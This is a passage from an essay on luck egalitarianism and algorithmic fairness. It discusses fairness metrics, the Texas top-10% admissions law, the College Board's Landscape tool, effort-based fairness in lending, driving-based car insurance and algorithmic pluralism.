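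Loi and colleagues accept an awkward consequence of this. If Black children are more likely to leave school, then among the children who receive the money, the white children will on average need it less than the Black children. The same effect appears in the imperfect loan model with equalised odds, where 86% of approved applicants from group A repay but only 73% of those from group B.

A case for predictive value parity is harder to find. The article describes an imaginary company that lets amateurs drive a Formula 1 car and recommends the race only to people it thinks are unlikely to die. If the recommendation itself gives a driver her claim to safety, drivers who receive it should be equally likely to survive, whatever group they belong to. The article acknowledges that this relies on a somewhat unusual moral theory and that in most real cases fairness may require neither metric.

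A luck egalitarian could use this principle by making responsibility the justification, but it would cover only part of what concerns her. Suppose a court is more likely to acquit innocent people born on odd dates than those born on even dates. Loi and colleagues would call the wrongful convictions unjust but wouldn't call the procedure unfair, because birth dates don't mark out a socially important group. To a luck egalitarian, the people wrongly convicted are worse off through bad brute luck, whether or not people who share their birth date see themselves as a group.

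Equal rates for groups can also hide unequal chances for individuals. A lender that approves 80% of repayers in both groups may always approve those with long credit histories and always refuse those with none. If some people lack a credit history only because they recently moved to the country, equalised odds won't detect their bad luck.

### When should approval rates be equal?

*On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2021) describes two steps at which differences between groups can arise. People develop the potential they were born with into actual abilities over their lives, and a lender or employer then measures those abilities imperfectly.

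In an example from the computer scientist Reuben Binns, women appear to repay loans less often than men. The records may be misleading because lenders let men pay late without recording it. Or women may really find it harder to repay because they are more often single parents. In that case, even perfectly accurate records would reflect social disadvantage.

This suggests using statistical parity if groups are born with equal potential and either biased measurement or injustice accounts for the later difference between them. Luck egalitarians would accept differences in ability only if they result from choices for which people are fully responsible. Hertweck and colleagues point out that one group is unlikely to contain more people who choose badly just by chance. If two large groups start with the same potential and end up different, something outside their members' control has probably influenced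 them.

This argument gives luck egalitarians a good reason to be suspicious of gaps between groups. But it doesn't show that every member of a group is equally excused, since the group's circumstances may affect some members much more than others.

Hertweck and colleagues then reject the rule as a general guide. In their first counterexample, poverty and discrimination force mothers in one group to live near polluting factories, so their babies are more likely to have a painful and life-shortening disorder. Doctors can identify and treat every affected pregnancy, but the treatment causes regular migraines. Suppose 20 pregnancies in 1,000 are affected in this group and 10 in 1,000 elsewhere. To equalise treatment rates, the doctors would have to leave some sick babies untreated or give migraines to people who would have been healthy. Injustice caused the difference in rates, but equalising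 treatment would benefit nobody.

Luck egalitarians can accept this conclusion because they want to equalise people's advantages, not how often doctors treat them. The case is a problem for statistical parity, which counts each treatment as a benefit even when it does harm. Statistical parity has the same problem with loans to people who will default.

In the second counterexample, drones rescue people from a flood. They save more people per flight in the crowded city than in the suburbs, so a model that maximises the number of rescues gives city residents ten times the chance of survival. One ethnic group lives mostly in the city and another mostly in the suburbs, because both have a mild and innocent preference for neighbours like themselves. Hertweck and colleagues think more equal chances would be fairer even though no injustice separated the groups, but they would balance this against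 the number of lives saved. They acknowledge that this example is less conclusive than the first.

A metric can assume the wrong principle of distribution as well as the wrong currency of equality. According to Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, metrics based on equal opportunity suit decisions about what people deserve, but not decisions that should follow need, strict equality or priority for the worst off. Kuppler and colleagues separate the prediction from the rule that uses it. An employment agency might predict that a man will still be unemployed in six months. That prediction could be a reason to spend more on him because he needs help, or to spend less because a course is unlikely to get him a job. Even if predictions were equally accurate for every group, the agency would still need a rule for choosing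 between these responses.

### What if one fact about her had been different?

Another metric, which computer scientists call *counterfactual fairness*, applies to individuals. Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a woman who should get the same result from a model as she would have got if she had been born a man. The metric looks promising for luck egalitarians, who could extend it beyond gender and race so that no other circumstance makes a difference to the result either.

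Philosophers have produced cases in which this metric still conflicts with luck egalitarianism. Suppose an internship requires fluent Spanish. Every student at the local school had to study a language and could have chosen Spanish, but some Hispanic students learned it at home. One of them, who studied French at school, passes the employer's Spanish test. If he had not been Hispanic, he would have failed, so the test is not counterfactually fair. But the other students could have chosen Spanish, so a luck egalitarian may not object when they fail.

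That verdict needs some qualification, because the Hispanic student could learn French and still qualify for the internship, while his classmates had to choose between the two. A luck egalitarian who follows Arneson would notice that their options were not equivalent. But she could still let the employer hire people who speak Spanish and object only to the unequal burden of learning it, whereas under the metric, the test itself is unfair.

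The metric can also miss unfairness. Suppose a law school admits only applicants who took a pre-law course, and only one of two nearby colleges offered it. Both colleges have the same mix of races and genders, and the course began after the students had enrolled. Changing an applicant's race or gender would not change the decision, so the rule passes the usual version of the metric. But students at the other college could not take the course. We could add the choice of college to the list of circumstances, but only once we knew why it mattered.

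Even with a longer list of protected attributes, counterfactual fairness can conflict with luck egalitarianism. Suppose a hospital has two doses of a drug for two equally ill patients and uses a model that maximises the total benefit. The model gives each patient one dose, and they recover equally well. If one patient's body had responded much better to the drug, the model would have given him both doses, so the decision is not counterfactually fair. But the patients are equally well off, so luck egalitarians who object only to inequalities would not object to it.

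### What the data leave out

Binns has a more basic doubt about whether models can apply the distinction. He considers COMPAS, a system that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It did not use race, but it used facts about defendants' families, friends and neighbourhoods. A luck egalitarian could object to using these facts even if they weren't connected with race, because people don't choose to grow up around crime.

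Even if a defendant chose his neighbourhood, the disadvantage that results may still be unfair. Binns suggests that someone might stay in a high-crime area to help the community. Thaysen and Albertsen's work on costly rescues gives luck egalitarians a reason to protect such a person from the consequences of that choice. A database that records only addresses can't distinguish this person from a neighbour who could not afford to leave or one who never thought about leaving.

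In a later paper, *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2020) imagines a college whose applicants from one group have lower test scores. If the admissions panel thinks discrimination lowers their scores by 100 points on average, it can treat a score of 1500 from that group like a score of 1600 from the other. If it thinks discrimination explains the whole gap, it could also aim for equal admission rates. If it thinks personal choices explain the gap, it has no such reason to do either. The panel therefore has to decide what caused the gap before it chooses a metric.

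In the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Graz University of Technology, 2026), Ferrara criticises audits that calculate one number for each group and compare it with a fixed threshold. When a group is small, that number may mostly reflect chance. For example, if two groups have 10 applicants each and every applicant has a 50% chance of approval, the groups' approval rates will differ by at least 20 percentage points about half the time.

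A single number also doesn't distinguish bias from differences that legitimate features explain. One of Ferrara's methods removes the influence of features such as education and tests whether a ranking still depends on gender or race. Another trains a second model to predict a person's group from the explanations of the first model's decisions. If its predictions are better than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently, even when their overall results are equal.

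These tests are better at detecting discrimination, but an auditor still has to decide that education is a legitimate feature. If some applicants went to poor schools, a luck egalitarian would attribute part of the difference in education to luck, and the first test would remove the influence that concerns her.

Binns thinks judging responsibility often requires facts about people's lives that the available data don't contain. A payment record, for example, doesn't show whether someone missed a payment because she was in hospital or because she spent the money on a holiday, and a lender could satisfy any of the three metrics without finding out which.

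## Can colleges, lenders and insurers separate choice from luck?

A lender may see a missed payment but not the hospital stay that caused it, and still has to approve or refuse the loan. Colleges and insurers also have to decide from a few recorded facts, most of which reflect both choice and luck.

### Ranking pupils within their own school

A Texas law comes close to Roemer's method. After a federal court ruled in 1996 against considering race in admissions, the legislature guaranteed a place at any public university to everyone in the top 10% of their high school class. The universities only need to know an applicant's class rank. In effect, each high school is one of Roemer's types, and the law treats two people with the same rank alike, even if one went to a much better school.

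*Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2021) recommends a similar approach for colleges in general, with applicants ranked against others in like circumstances and the top candidates admitted from each group. The paper points out that a college can't use these rankings to choose between the top candidates of different groups. The Texas law settles this by taking the same share of every class.

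Black, Denning and Rothstein (2022), in *Winners and Losers?*, studied how the law affected people who left high school between 1996 and 2002. Their data had no class ranks from before the law, so they used machine learning to estimate who would have been in the top 10%. They followed high-ranking pupils at schools that had sent few students to the University of Texas at Austin, and pupils just below the top 10% at schools that had sent many. They compared both groups with pupils the law was unlikely to affect.

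The high-ranking pupils became more likely to attend UT Austin and to earn a degree. There is some evidence that their earnings were also higher seven to nine years after high school, but this result depends more on the estimation method. The pupils just below the top 10% at the other schools moved to less selective public universities, but they were no less likely to graduate and earned no less.

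The law seems to have had much less effect on which schools students come from. *Uniform Admissions, Unequal Access* (Cortes and Klasik, 2020) examines 18 years of enrolment at UT Austin and Texas A&M, the state's two most selective public universities. Schools outside the suburbs became more likely to send at least one student, but few did so regularly, and the traditional feeder schools still sent far more. Schools in programmes that offered scholarships, mentoring and tutoring became much more likely to send students, perhaps because a guaranteed place does little for someone who can't afford to take it.

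Class rank also doesn't adjust for differences in circumstances between pupils at the same school. Suppose Carla's daughter and Dev's daughter are schoolmates, but Carla's daughter has a private tutor while Dev's daughter spends her evenings looking after her brothers. The two are compared directly under the law, and the tutor's help counts as Carla's daughter's own effort.

Families can also change a pupil's rank by choosing an easier school. In *Jockeying for Position*, Cullen, Long and Reback estimate that at least 5% of pupils who stood to gain from this and had a realistic choice of schools chose a different school to improve their chances of reaching the top 10%. These pupils often chose the neighbourhood school over a more competitive one, and they typically displaced minority students from the top 10%. A displaced pupil may have worked as hard as before but had worse luck in her classmates.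 Few people could do this, so the overall effect was small, and other pupils at the neighbourhood school may have gained from having an able classmate.

The value of a given class rank also depends on how many people want a place. Since 2009 the law has let UT Austin limit automatic admission to 75% of its places for new students from Texas. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the university would tighten its threshold from the top 6% to the top 5% for autumn 2026, and the Texas Education Agency's *The University of Texas at Austin Automatic Admission Policy* (2025) confirms the same threshold for 2027. UT Austin (2025) notes in its letter to the state that applications have risen because there are more high school graduates. A student who finished in the top 8% of her class in 2000 was guaranteed a place, but a student with the same rank today might not be.

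### Showing colleges an applicant's surroundings

The College Board, which runs the SAT admissions test, offered colleges a more flexible tool called Landscape, which gave admissions staff information about an applicant's school and neighbourhood without using race. According to Briefly's *Why Did College Board End Best Admissions Product?*, the information included the economic make-up of the applicant's class, the school's SAT scores and how many pupils took advanced courses. A score of 1200 might look ordinary until the college learned that hardly anyone at the applicant's school scored above 1000.

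Landscape let each college decide how much of a low score to attribute to circumstances. This allowed staff to consider the rest of the application, but two staff members could treat the same applicant quite differently. Its information also described places rather than families, so a surgeon's son in a poor district could benefit from his neighbours' poverty.

The College Board began testing the tool in 2016, and Higher Education Today's *New College Board Service Provides Additional Admissions, Student Advising Resources* (2019) described plans for wider use. *College Board Removes Tool to Find Low-Income, High-Achieving Students* mentions a 2022 study in which the tool slightly raised disadvantaged applicants' chances of admission but did not increase the number who enrolled.

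In September 2025 the College Board announced it was discontinuing Landscape, citing changes in federal and state policy. Diverse: Issues In Higher Education's *College Board Ends Tool That Helped Colleges Find Disadvantaged Students* links the decision to pressure from the Trump administration and legal scrutiny from Students for Fair Admissions, the group that defeated affirmative action in the Supreme Court. The education professor Julie Park argued in an op-ed, summarised in the University of Maryland College of Education's *RIP Landscape*, that the decision undermines efforts to admit more students from low-income families.

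### How far a refused borrower has to go

A lender can't simply approve the top tenth of every group, because some of those people might be unable to repay. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) instead looks at what refused applicants would have to do to get approved. Suppose some would have to raise their income by $200 and others by $400. If those who need the larger increase are mostly women, women face a harder route to a loan even if the lender approves men and women at the same rate.

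Effort here means the burden of the easiest set of changes that would lead to approval, not how hard someone has worked so far. This is close to Cohen's question of whether a badly off person could overcome her disadvantage now, and how great a burden that would be. Fang and colleagues use a simple model in which an applicant's effort is the shortfall in her score divided by the most that one unit of effort can raise it.

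*Causal effort* also accounts for knock-on effects. Suppose an applicant is 12 points short and can change only her income. Each extra $1,000 adds 2 points directly and another point by lowering her debt-to-income ratio. She therefore needs another $4,000, rather than the $6,000 she would need without the knock-on effect. *Causal effort parity* requires refused applicants in each group to have the same average causal effort.

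Fang and colleagues tested their approach on 9,195 American mortgages from 2018. About 93% of both women and men had repaid without falling seriously behind, and their average credit scores were nearly the same. Yet even when the model met any of the three common fairness metrics, women who were refused needed more effort to be approved than men who were refused.

The researchers then trained the model to reduce this gap. When they ignored knock-on effects, the gap shrank by about 60% with little loss of accuracy. When they included those effects, it shrank by more than 90%, but the predictions became less accurate and the lender's expected losses rose.

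These figures are somewhat uncertain. Lenders had granted every mortgage in the data, so the "refused" applicants were borrowers the model would have turned down. The difference between men and women also varied a lot across the experiment's five runs.

Fang and colleagues warn that a gap in effort isn't by itself evidence of unfair treatment, since one group's refused applicants may be further from approval for reasons that affect repayment. They would take the gap as a reason to check whether a lender could reduce the burden without taking on much more risk. A luck egalitarian might still call the gap unfair if, for example, employers had underpaid the women. But that objection would be to their pay, and it wouldn't follow that the lender should have approved them.

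Equal averages can also hide a change for the worse. Suppose two refused women need efforts of 4 and 6, and refused men need 3 on average. The lender then changes its model and refuses two more women, who each need an effort of 1. If nothing else changes, the women's average falls from 5 to 3, so the lender achieves parity by refusing more women. Fang and colleagues think training for parity may have led their own model to refuse some borderline applicants.

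The measure also depends on how hard researchers assume each change is. In one example, the model rejects an applicant with an income of $92,000. One plan for approval is to earn about $7,000 more and raise the credit score by 14 points, and another is to earn about $99,000 more and raise the score by 6 points. The method rates these plans as almost equally hard, at 0.1587 and 0.1602, although few people could double their income as easily as they could add $7,000 to it. Both plans also require a second borrower, and having a partner or relative who can share a mortgage is largely luck.

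### Charging for how people drive

Car insurers have long set prices by facts such as age and address. Many now also offer policies that use a phone or a device in the car to record speed, braking and the time of each journey. Luck egalitarians have reason to prefer these policies, because people have more control over how they drive than over their age.

Suppose an accident costs 4,000, and its likelihood depends on how people drive and where they live. The table covers four kinds of driver in equal numbers and leaves out the insurer's other costs.

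| Driver | Chance of an accident | Expected cost | Price by postcode | Price by driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, city | 6% | 240 | 400 | 180 |
| Reckless, city | 14% | 560 | 400 | 420 |
| Careful, suburb | 3% | 120 | 200 | 180 |
| Reckless, suburb | 7% | 280 | 200 | 420 |

Under postcode pricing, the careful city driver pays twice as much as the reckless suburban one. If an insurer prices by driving alone, careful drivers pay the same wherever they live. But a competitor could then offer careful suburban drivers 130 and reckless ones 300 and still make a profit. The first insurer would be left with city drivers who cost more than they pay. A rule against using postcodes therefore has to apply to every insurer.

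Neither fact cleanly separates choice from luck. Ana may live in the city only because she can't afford to leave. If she cleans offices at night, the device records risky night driving, although she had little choice about her hours. She may also brake hard more often because children play in her street.

Drivers can also change what the device records without driving any better, for example by leaving their phone at home when they plan to speed. And a full record of someone's journeys may reveal that she visits a cancer clinic or a mosque. Khan and colleagues describe a similar danger in hiring, where software could infer a disability from the groups people join on social media. People might then avoid those groups. Sorting people more accurately can therefore restrict their freedom and expose facts they are ashamed of.

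Pricing car insurance by age is less of a problem than it seems, at least if we compare whole lives. If everyone pays more at 20 and less at 50, people who drive for most of their lives come out roughly even. But genes don't change with age, so someone charged more for hers would pay more all her life. Suppose one person in 100 has a gene that raises the expected cost of her insurance from 1,000 to 10,000. If an insurer ignores the gene, everyone pays 1,090. People who didn't yet know their own genes would probably accept an extra 90 to avoid the risk of paying 10,000, which is the reasoning behind Dworkin's hypothetical insurance market.

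But real customers may know their genes. If insurers can't ask about them, people with high-risk genes have a reason to buy more cover and other people have a reason to buy less, which pushes up the price. A government can prevent this by making the insurance compulsory. In the United States, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 forbids health insurers to base premiums on genetic information, but it doesn't cover life insurance.

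### When the law rules out the adjustment

Roemer's types often include race and gender, but discrimination law may forbid institutions from treating people differently on those grounds. Sometimes the law and luck egalitarianism agree. Insurers in the European Union have had to charge men and women the same since December 2012, and nobody chooses their sex. But a ban on different treatment can stop a college or lender from making up for a disadvantage.

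Fang and colleagues' method uses gender to train the model but not to score applicants. They call this use of gender in training sensitive in regulated credit markets. They suggest that lenders start by auditing their models for gaps in effort, and train models to reduce those gaps only if they have legal authority to do so.

Institutions can replace a circumstance they are forbidden to consider with another, as Texas did by using schools in place of race. But this works only to the extent that the two are correlated. Cortes and Klasik cite an estimate that the law restored only about a third of the racial and ethnic diversity that Texas universities lost with affirmative action. The Texas approach also relies on segregation, since ranking pupils within schools does little for minority students unless many of them attend separate schools. The end of Landscape suggests that even a tool that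 leaves out race may be vulnerable to legal pressure.

### Deciding too late

Even if the law allowed every adjustment, a decision about an adult would come late. Khan and colleagues argue that by the time an automated system assesses someone, it can't give her the chances she missed to build up her qualifications. It can only treat her as if she had those qualifications or look for some other way to help.

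They also doubt that anyone could work out how much of a qualification a person is responsible for. In their example, a child grows up in a circus family and has a talent for acrobatics. She practises hard, so her family gives her more training, which encourages her to practise harder. Every part of her skill is due to both her effort and her luck. In *Does the End Justify the Means?*, Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2023) make the related point that the causes of an inequality between groups can't be deduced from the observed data alone.

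Even if employers and lenders could separate choice from luck, they might not want to. A bank needs borrowers who will repay, even if others would have repaid with better luck. Khan and colleagues suggest that an institution should instead decide which qualifications it needs and use its decisions to help people develop the rest. For example, a law firm could require paralegals to have a certificate, choose whom to interview by lottery from everyone who has one, and train the people it hires.

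This approach suits colleges best, because their purpose is to teach. A bank can't change a risky applicant's childhood, though it could offer her a smaller loan that helps her build a good credit record.

Khan and colleagues also think not every head start needs correcting. They see no problem in circus families raising acrobats, as long as family background doesn't determine who succeeds in almost every field. A luck egalitarian can accept this if the other children have equally good prospects elsewhere, but would object if acrobats ended up much better off than everyone else.

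### Is rough sorting better than none?

These obstacles rule out precise judgements about individuals, but an institution that ignores circumstances makes mistakes too. Suppose bad schools lower their pupils' test scores by between 60 and 140 points, with an average of 100. A college that adds 100 points to each of these pupils' scores will be wrong by at most 40 points, while a college that adds nothing will be wrong by at least 60.

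Rough sorting works less well when people in the same group have very different lives. Suppose half of the pupils lose 200 points and the other half, who have private tutors, lose none. Adding 100 points to every score would make each one wrong by 100, the same average error as leaving the scores alone. A college could do better by finding out who had a tutor, but it would have to ask more intrusive questions.

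How much harm a mistake does also matters. The Texas law is about as rough as a rule can be, but the people who lost places at UT Austin don't seem to have suffered lower earnings or graduation rates. Black and colleagues conclude that the law, introduced for equity, also seems to have improved efficiency. This is a good reason to accept rough sorting in admissions, but a weaker one where people have no good alternative, such as a patient who misses out on a transplant.

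Someone still has to choose which circumstances count, and arguably it should be voters or their representatives. In Texas, elected legislators chose to compare pupils within schools, and they can change the rule if the public dislikes the results. Borrowers, by contrast, can't vote on a lender's assumptions about effort, and few know what those assumptions are.

A vote can authorise a government to use a list of circumstances, but it doesn't make the list correct. Cullen and colleagues report that in 2007 the Texas legislature rejected a plan to limit automatic admission to half of UT Austin's places, because some members wanted to protect their constituents' access, particularly in rural areas. Two years later it agreed to a limit of 75%. Neither figure was based on a judgement about how much pupils are responsible for, but the 75% limit was a public compromise that the losing side could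 try to reverse.

### More routes to a good life

The legal scholar Joseph Fishkin proposes making each judgement matter less. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2024) applies his idea to decisions made by software. It begins with a society that the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined, in which warriors have all the wealth and prestige, and everyone takes a single test at 16 that decides who becomes a warrior. Warriors' children eat better and get more training, so they usually pass.

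Even if the society sent every child to the same warrior academy from birth, a child with no talent for fighting would still have no route to a good life, however gifted she was at music. Fishkin calls the test a *bottleneck*, a narrow place that people have to pass through to reach many opportunities. A bottleneck is more severe if it affects more people and opportunities, and if it is harder to get around. Jain and colleagues think a severe bottleneck can be a reason to act even if the test itself is legitimate.

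Software can create such a bottleneck when many institutions use the same system. Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants. If their decisions are independent, an applicant has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being rejected by all ten. If they all use the same software and it always gives the same answer, the chance is 1 in 2. Jain and colleagues cite a finding that more than 30% of Fortune 100 companies used the same service to screen CVs.

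Using ten different systems wouldn't help if they all rejected the same people. Jain and colleagues therefore care most about whether many kinds of people can reach opportunities they value. A single system could achieve this if it included some randomness, so that it didn't always reject the same applicants. Another solution is to stop one judgement from affecting others. New York City, for instance, requires employers to ignore applicants' credit histories, so someone who falls behind on a loan is less likely to be turned down for a job because of it.

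This proposal appeals to luck egalitarians because an institution that mistakes bad luck for bad choices does less damage if people have other chances. The Texas results fit this well, since the students who lost their places at UT Austin could still go to other public universities. But more routes to good jobs don't create more of those jobs. If 1,000 people compete for 10 well-paid positions, 990 will miss out no matter how many tests employers use, and a luck egalitarian would still ask whether the gap in pay is fair.

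Having more institutions to choose from also helps less when all of them have good reason to consider the same fact. Someone with a gene for a serious disease could apply to twenty life insurers and get a high quote from each. A rule that stopped all of them from using genetic test results would help her more.
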